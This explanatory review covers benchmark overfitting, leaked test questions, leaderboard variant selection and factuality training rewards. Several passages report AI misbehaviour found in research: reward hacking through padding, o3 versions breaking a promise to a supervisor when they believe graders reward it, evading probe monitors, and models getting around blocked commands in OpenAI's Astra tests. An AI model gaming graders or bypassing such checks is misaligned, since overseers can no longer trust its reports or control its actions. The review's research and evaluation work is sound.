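*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores matched closely across submissions as a whole, and the organisers of the exception confirmed that their split had not been properly random. In a speech recognition contest, competitors made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public examples, a ratio at which worst-case theory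 gives no guarantee. Yet among the top 10% of submissions, private scores were only about a point higher than public scores. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, with a similar number of submissions, the top public scores were too high by only about a point.

The four largest accuracy contests showed signs of some adaptation. Gaps too big to be easily explained by chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is the order adaptive overfitting would produce. The larger gaps came from contests with very little independent test data, such as one with 90 public examples and another with brain recordings from seven people.

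Later evidence is more mixed. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which public and private scores clearly diverged, but it highlights those with the largest average gaps, so it is weak evidence of how common such gaps are. *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper on a search engine benchmark, compared rankings on 5,793 public queries with rankings on 45 private ones. The public leader would be expected to rank third or fourth on the private set, although any ranking based on so few queries is uncertain.

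Small private tests can also be used heavily. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. They acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The contest is closer to a company's internal evaluation than ImageNet is, since the tasks were secret but the scores were not. Finding out how much the scores were inflated would require a comparison with fresh tasks.

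### Why reuse did so little harm

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the 2019 results as a deep surprise. One possible explanation is that researchers mostly pay attention to clear improvements over the previous best, as in Blum and Hardt's Ladder. Another is that they try only a narrow range of models. Recht and colleagues point out that people train image classifiers with similar algorithms on the same data, and discard any that fit the training data badly. The worst-case attack requires models that differ from one another in arbitrary ways, which ordinary research rarely produces.

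*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that a pair was, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Because similar models tend to make the same errors, researchers could test about four times as many of them with the same statistical guarantee. Agreement also stayed high among CIFAR-10 models produced by large automated searches, which are closer to how a company might tune a training recipe.

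The size of the test also matters. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure more than 250,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, even without allowing for similarity between the models. This assumes that researchers fix the models in advance, but it still leaves a lot of room for reuse. A factuality test with 1,000 prompts leaves much less room. If 8% of a model's answers contain an error, the standard error for that one model is almost 0.9 percentage points.

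Several of these explanations may be true at once. They also depend on how people happened to work, so developers could overfit the same test faster if they searched more aggressively or tried more varied models.

### Leaked questions in language models

Leaks are a bigger concern for language models than for image classifiers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) studied leaks of GSM8k, OpenAI's public set of school arithmetic problems. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models, and named the new set GSM1k.

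They took more care than most to check that the new problems weren't harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k was released, also each scored about the same on both sets.

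The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the old problems than on the new ones, while the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

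Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the old problems, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. This probability had a correlation of 0.36 with the drop in accuracy, so leaks probably explain some of the overfitting but not all of it. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, gave the old problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a reward model trained on synthetic solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to solve GSM8k problems. They also suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark or chosen final checkpoints by their benchmark scores. The developers of the Llemma models found a few leaked problems in their training data, but those models showed minimal overfitting.

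Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, took overfitting to an extreme by training small models directly on test questions. One model had only 139 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. After training on nine of the ten tests in HELM Lite, a public suite, it beat the best published score on all nine, including 99.4% on GSM8k against a previous best of 95.6%. It scored zero on the tenth test. A fresh test would expose this sort of cheating immediately. Adaptive overfitting is harder to spot because the model may have real ability and a score only a few points too high.

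New questions can also leak after training if the model has web access. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025), cites an experiment in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data. A developer that tests a model with search tools therefore needs to control what the model can look up as well as what it trained on.

### Tests that expire after one use

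*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArxivRollBench, which deals with leaks by using each set of questions only once. Every six months, the system turns passages from recent papers on the preprint site arXiv into multiple-choice questions. A model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps in a passage, or choose the text that comes next. Liang and colleagues publish each set of questions after testing.

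Liang and colleagues compare results on the new test with scores on older public benchmarks. If a model scores *P* on a public test and *C* on the new one, the basic measure is 2(*P* − *C*)/(*P* + *C*). A model with 60% on the public test and 30% on the new one would get 0.67. The full "rugged score" is the average of this ratio for tests in matching subjects plus the same ratio for the remaining tests. It ranged from 0.48 to 1.41 across 14 models and was highest in the Phi and Qwen families. They interpret high values as evidence that public benchmarks overstate a model's ability.

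But the new questions differ in kind from the old ones. A model might know a lot of biology and still be bad at putting sentences from a biology paper in order. GSM1k came with evidence that its problems were about as hard as the original ones, but this test has no such evidence. Much of the rugged score could therefore reflect a harder or different task.

Some results also suggest a problem with the test procedure. On the sentence-ordering questions, where random guessing among four options would get 25%, Qwen3-8B scored about 30%, but the larger Qwen3-14B scored only about 5% and Phi-4-Reasoning about 2%. Liang and colleagues limited each answer to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut off models that reason at length before answering. The commercial models' scores were also noisy, with standard errors of about 7 points in most subjects.

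ArxivRollBench may be more useful for comparing models than for measuring how far their public scores are inflated. Its rankings correlated moderately (0.61 to 0.76) with those of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, though the Arena has had its own problems with selection.

### Publishing the best of many variants

On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that scores 20 points higher should win about 53%.

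For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names and could choose which to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their evidence includes experiments that others could repeat.

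In one experiment, researchers submitted two copies of the same Cohere model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. In another, two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A company that could see both scores and publish only one would naturally choose the higher.

How much a company gains from testing several variants is less clear. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and noted that the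 confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped.

The overlap doesn't remove the selection problem, because a developer who picks the higher of two equally good results still benefits from noise. The intervals for the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If 27 equally good variants had scores this noisy, the highest score would on average be about 21 points too high. More votes per variant would reduce this error, which helps explain LMArena's lower estimate. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so some of the simulated gain came from finding a better model, which would be a real improvement, at least by the standards of Arena voters.

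LMArena also argued that the part of the gain due to luck disappears as new users vote on the released model. This is an advantage over a fixed test, where the winner would keep most of that gain if it were run again on the same prompts. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner. Under a policy updated in May 2025, LMArena lets all providers test multiple variants, but if more than 10 were tested in parallel, it marks the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. Fresh votes reduce the benefit of a lucky score, but they don't show how the unpublished variants did.

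Fresh votes also can't correct for a model that has specialised in what Arena users ask and like. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data, then compared them with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with answers judged by a language model. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with a 30% share and 49.9% with 70%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the same models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replied that a fixed test with an automated judge does not represent its live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to using the exact numbers, but the experiment still shows that training on similar prompts can raise a score without improving performance elsewhere.

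Llama 4 was a more direct case of a score that did not describe the product. Even an accurate score for one version of a model is poor evidence about another. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the Arena, but users found it weaker than some models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that the tested version may have differed from the public one and been "optimized for conversationality". According to the website Skila AI, the experimental version scored 1417, while the released model ranked 32nd. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

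### Checking the scores that developers report

A simpler worry is that developers publish scores that nobody else can reproduce. Epoch AI checked this by running one leading model from each of eight companies on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, and comparing the results with the companies' figures. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed.

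Seven companies had published their own scores, which averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5 had a reported score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's test. The largest gap in a company's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a reported score of 69.8% and scored 67.0%. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the check could have missed small exaggerations but would probably have caught large ones.

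This is good evidence against widespread misreporting on that benchmark, but not against overfitting, because Epoch AI used the same questions as the companies. A model that had memorised the answers would have done equally well in both tests.

### From public tests to private rewards

Most of this evidence comes from people choosing among models by their scores on public tests. Reinforcement learning toward a private test could cause more overfitting, since rewards carry far more information about a test than leaderboard scores do. The similarity that limited overfitting on ImageNet may also help less here, since the training deliberately changes how a model answers. Math-Shepherd may be an example of overfitting through a reward model, but Zhang and colleagues could only guess at the cause.

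Rebuilding a factuality test with new prompts could also fail to reveal overfitting if the developer keeps the grader it used as a reward in training. A model that had learned to exploit that grader could score as well on the new prompts as on the old ones.

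## Experiments that train a model on a factuality score

Researchers can learn what a reward does to a model by training on one score and judging the result with another score not used in training. The second score should be closer to what users want, which usually makes it expensive. For long factual answers, it could mean paying people to check dozens of claims per answer. The first systematic experiments avoided this cost by using a large model instead of human judges.

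### How far a reward model can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have thought the model was still improving.

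The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-*n* sampling, where the model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The gold score then follows *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the gold score peaks at *d* = 5, where the gain is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At *d* = 10 the gain is 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's.

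These constants are only illustrative. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and his co-authors chose their formula using data up to *n* = 1,000. It still fitted well when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2.

For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*). This curve peaks at log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1 and returns to zero at log *d* = *a*/*b*, so the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-*n*.

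Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a penalty on KL divergence did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so its effect was like that of stopping training earlier. Gao and his co-authors warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

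*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

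Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their idealised model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation adds risk with no expected benefit. They tested the effect of *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy closely followed √log *M*. For the smallest proxies, log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that the gain grows slowly with more data. Under the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain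 by only about 40%.

Unlike these reward models, a factuality grader looks up evidence. This should make it harder for a model to pass off false claims as true, though it may still be easy to get a high score with a poor answer.

### Rewarding the share of supported claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a factuality score. They graded answers with VeriScore, which checks each claim against web search results. The basic reward was *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. They could also add a small bonus for detail, based on log(1 + *F*), and another for relevance, which the model earned if a judge preferred its answer to one from the starting model.

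They then tested each version on six sets of fact-seeking prompts and had GPT-4o compare that version's answers with the starting model's. The table shows averages over the six sets.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
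| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Share, relevance and a little detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Share, relevance and more detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the share of supported claims made the answers much more factual but less useful. Adding the detail bonus raised the factuality score further but made the answers even worse, because the model padded them with true but general statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A developer who chose among these models by the share of supported claims would have picked the one whose answers GPT-4o liked least.

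The relevance bonus fixed most of this with few drawbacks. With it, the share of claims that were unsupported fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The average answer had 10.8 unsupported claims, down from 22.1, and more supported ones than before. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also took some care to avoid grading the model with the same tools that had trained it. Training used a faster version of VeriScore built on a different language model, and a much weaker judge of relevance than GPT-4o. But both versions of VeriScore work in the same way, and no human checked the results. The researchers cited an estimate that human checking costs $4 per answer.

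In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this work and four other methods of factuality training. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. With Meta's reward, the share of supported claims rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell. However, this run used a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small add-on to the model, so it is weak evidence against Meta's result. When Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to the same starting model and ran the same tests on each resulting model, they found only two significant improvements in factuality. One was a small gain on biographies with Meta's reward, after a filter had removed irrelevant claims, and the other came from a model that had learned to answer in a single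 short sentence.

Their analysis also shows that the reward encourages padding even without a detail bonus. An answer consisting of one correct claim earns 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, while one consisting of twenty earns 20/21, or about 0.95. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Meta's reward, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

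This shows that filler raises the reward, but there is less evidence that training added filler to the model's answers. On biographies, the filter removed about 12% of the supported claims from the untrained model's answers and 11% from the trained model's. On general questions, it removed 20% before training and 25% after. The filter was also too strict, since two human annotators judged that only 55% of the claims it removed should have been removed.

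Where the two annotators agreed, the grader, VeriScore, was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would penalize many true claims for which the search had found no support, and a model might learn to stick to well-documented facts. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the ranking of the methods changed and the measured share of supported claims fell by about 20 points, a larger difference than the choice of training method made.

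Models that answer from supplied documents can take other shortcuts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes how a reward for agreeing with the source can favour sentences copied from it, or sentences with so little content that they are unlikely to be wrong. Its remedy includes checking each sentence against the question alone, to identify those that add nothing to what the question already implies.

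### Rewarding answers without a single error

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with a stricter reward, which was 1 if a judge found every factual sentence in the answer supported and 0 otherwise. They also measured coverage, using a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should include.

On four sets of factual prompts, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage fell from 45.9% to 33.4% and the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7. The model also got worse at creative writing, where its win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. For the second model, a version of Llama trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while the average number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

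Much of this gain could have come from shorter answers alone. If errors fall at random and 21.4% of 16-sentence answers are free of them, each sentence has about a 90.8% chance of being supported. At that rate, an answer with 11.7 sentences would be free of errors about 32% of the time, which accounts for roughly half of Qwen's improvement. The same calculation for the Llama model gives 50%, almost the full 51.2%. These are rough estimates, because real errors cluster and the averages combine four sets that differ. They fit Wang and colleagues' observation that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the share of fully supported answers.

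The best compromise was a weighted sum of full support (0.5), coverage (0.4) and relevance (0.1). With this reward, Qwen3-4B gave fully supported answers 27.3% of the time and covered 49.9% of the expected points. Coverage was part of the reward, so better evidence comes from the creative writing test, where the win rate rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. The Llama model also improved on all of these measures. Each component of the reward got worse when it was left out. For example, when Wang and colleagues rewarded coverage alone, only 9.7% of Qwen's answers were fully supported.

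Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had more success with an all-or-nothing reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user questions. A judge compared each answer with documents retrieved from the web, and the reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it did. The rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On short questions, the number of wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA, largely because the model learned to say "I don't know". When asked to guess anyway, it was about as accurate as before.

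The results probably differ partly because the two rewards score claims that the judge can't verify differently. Wang and colleagues counted an unsupported sentence as a failure, so the safest strategy was to leave it out. Under the other reward, the model could keep a true claim even if the search had found no evidence for it. It could also have earned rewards for invented details that no document contradicted, but the final test would have caught many of these, because it counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. The test also used different judges from training. The fall in errors is therefore stronger evidence of real improvement than a gain on the reward would be.

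The claim that the model kept its other skills needs more caution. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a reward based on the share of supported claims. But Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, a sensible precaution that makes those tests development data.

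### Rewarding "I don't know"

Short questions with known answers are easier to grade, and a developer can set the exact score for an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a training reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for a confidence level of 0.5.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with search results. On CRAG's test questions, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Three judges gave similar results on CRAG. Averaged across three other question sets that the model had not trained on, wrong answers fell from 58% to 19% and correct answers rose from 34% to 40%. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, also rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

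Without search results, errors on the three new sets still fell from 56% to 22%, but the share of correct answers also fell slightly, from 29% to 28%. A Qwen model's share of correct answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6% across all four sets. This makes sense if training mostly teaches a model to recognise what it doesn't know, since practice on a few thousand questions can't teach it facts about everything else. When search results are provided, the model can also learn to use them better.

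For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained the Llama model with a reward of −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. This version answered more CRAG questions correctly (60.3%), but it got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained. Scoring abstention as neutral therefore halved the errors while losing fewer than four correct answers per hundred questions.

They also changed the score for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

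| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results change in the direction the formula predicts. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions but also 6.1 correct ones. A developer who published only the error rate could therefore report an improvement just by changing this setting.

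A reward for abstaining that helps one model can make a weaker one stop answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards on medical multiple-choice questions. With a reward of 0.3, the two-billion-parameter model Granite-3.3-2B made no errors because it stopped answering altogether. With the same reward, Qwen-3-4B declined to answer 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reinforce. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a different reward, describes excessive refusal and lower accuracy as common problems with methods that explicitly reward abstention.

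Some metrics also make a model appear more knowledgeable when it abstains. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When they tested its published model on SimpleQA, the score rose from 2.00 to 5.71. But the model declined most of the questions, and the metric excluded refusals, so the score rose mechanically as the model answered less.

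### Using a model's internal features as the reward

Checking claims with web searches is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper signal at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. A language model produces internal values called activations as it writes, and a small program called a probe can learn to read information from them, such as how likely a claim is to be false. Researchers had mostly used probes to monitor models, but Prasad and colleagues used them to train one, so their work is a useful test of what happens when a monitoring signal becomes a reward.

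In one experiment, researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web search to label claims in answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used the labels to train two kinds of probe. Monitoring probes found factual claims and estimated whether each was false. When they flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Reward probes then estimated whether Gemma's response had fixed the problem, and reinforcement learning favoured responses with higher scores. Using probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

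The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model writing more accurate text unaided. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Adding the monitoring probes and inserted corrections to the original model reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so much of the benefit did not depend on the new training.

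The side effects were small. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made an average of 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply learned to make fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Most scores on general benchmarks moved by a point or less, although MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

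Prasad and colleagues found no sign that training against the reward probes had taught the model to evade them, a risk researchers have often warned about when training against a monitor. They ran the probes on activations from the original model and from the trained one, then used each set of scores to pick the best of 32 corrections. The chosen corrections succeeded about as often with either set. The probes could therefore still distinguish good corrections from bad ones after training had optimised for their scores, although this comparison used only one training run.

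It is less clear whether training made hallucinations harder for the monitoring probes to detect, because Prasad and colleagues do not give the same figures for the untrained model under the same conditions. After training, about 85% to 88% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they detected 56% to 61% of all false claims. Training never rewarded the model for avoiding these probes, so they are closer to a monitor that a developer has kept separate.

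The experiment was also a fairly gentle test. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model in training could affect its reward only through what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard might fail with more optimisation. They also measured the final results with much the same Gemini procedure that had produced the labels for the probes. If Gemini made a consistent error, the probes could have learned it, and the final test would have missed it too. The researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

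### When a model learns what the grader wants

In all these experiments, a model might learn to be accurate, or it might learn to predict what the grader will accept. Both strategies earn the same reward when the grader is right. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the grader's scores don't match what the user or developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, graders favour single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favours double ones. They trained a second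 copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies tended to use whichever style their documents had graders favouring, the model was giving more weight to the grader than to the leadership.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other party was OpenAI's leadership, users or European law. The increase was clear on some tests but weak or uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the results changed little over the run. This makes it less likely that the increase came only from later versions being better at absorbing the documents.

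Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader would reward.

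They checked their method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The method may therefore overstate how much a model cares about graders at any one stage, though this would not easily explain an increase during training. On one coding habit, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

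These experiments did not involve factual questions, and they used versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released. If reinforcement learning on a factuality score has a similar effect, the model may give the answer it expects the grader to accept, even when it has reason to think the answer is wrong. Human experts or a grader that makes different mistakes might catch this.

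## What developers disclose about keeping tests apart from training

Outsiders can't tell from a score alone how a developer used the test, so they depend on what the developer discloses. Some developers openly recommend using tests as targets.

### Why developers treat tests as targets

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a guide for companies that use its models, recommends a three-step cycle. First, a team of engineers and subject experts writes down what the system should do, with dozens of example inputs and the output an expert would want for each. The team then tests the system under realistic conditions to find out how it fails. Finally, the team works on fixing those failures. Experts review ambiguous or costly cases from live use, and the team adds their judgements to the test and uses them to update "prompts, tools, or models".

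Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives engineers similar advice and suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. A team without tests learns about problems from complaints and can't easily tell a real decline from noise. A test can also settle how the system should handle an unusual case when two engineers read the same specification differently. Anthropic writes that tests give a team "a clear hill to climb" and define "metrics researchers can optimize against".

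The argument is strong because a developer has to optimise for something. Engineers can't work out what to change from an instruction to make the model more truthful, but they can from a thousand conversations in which users caught errors. Experts can inspect those conversations, and everyone on the team can see whether a change helped. A developer that refused to optimise for such a test would still have to rely on proxies, either its engineers' impressions or public benchmarks that are further from what its users need.

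OpenAI's cycle, however, uses the same expert judgements to build the test and to improve the system, so the final score may overstate the gain. Neither guide advises teams to set aside examples until the system is final. Both recommend other checks, including A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. A business that runs these checks may not need a held-out test, but readers of a release announcement usually see only the test scores.

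Anthropic also warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimisation. A team that tests only whether a model searches the web when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team therefore included questions the model should answer from memory, and needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. A factuality test that counts errors but ignores missing information is one-sided in the same way.

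Developers also change their tests, which can raise a score without any change to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public test of whether a model can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Corrections like these make a test more accurate, but they can introduce bias if a team looks harder for faults when a score is disappointing. Anthropic's rule is not to take any score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. This would reduce the bias if the team checked high scores as carefully as low ones.

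### What OpenAI states about Astra's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on September 3, makes several specific statements about tests and training. OpenAI revised the card six days after the release to clarify how training relates to its alignment tests, which check whether the model respects limits and reports its work honestly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, gives the main alignment results but lacks the revised card's sentence directing readers to the information on how these tests relate to training.

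| Test | OpenAI's statement about training |
|---|---|
| Respecting a blocked command or an access warning (two tests) | Built after training ended |
| Leaving a planted security weakness alone | No training tasks built to target this test, but training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere |
| Refusing a fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced no training data |
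| Resisting attackers that adapt over several messages | Attackers held out and "quite different" from those used in training |
| Exploiting recently disclosed software flaws | All flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff |
| Avoiding factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | None |

The first of the two tests built after training begins just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe. The tested model passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In the other test, where the barrier was something like an access-denied error, the failure rate fell from 64% to 19%.

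Neither test could have influenced Astra's training, because neither existed then. This rules out leaked prompts, training on the test's failures, and using its score as a reward. It doesn't rule out training on similar situations, and OpenAI describes teaching Astra common sense for work with tools and access to other systems. The gain is real if Astra learned to respect limits in general. But it may have learned to recognise only a few kinds of barrier that OpenAI's staff tend to write, and the new tests might not reveal this because they may contain the same kinds. A test's date also doesn't show how the developer chose which results to publish.

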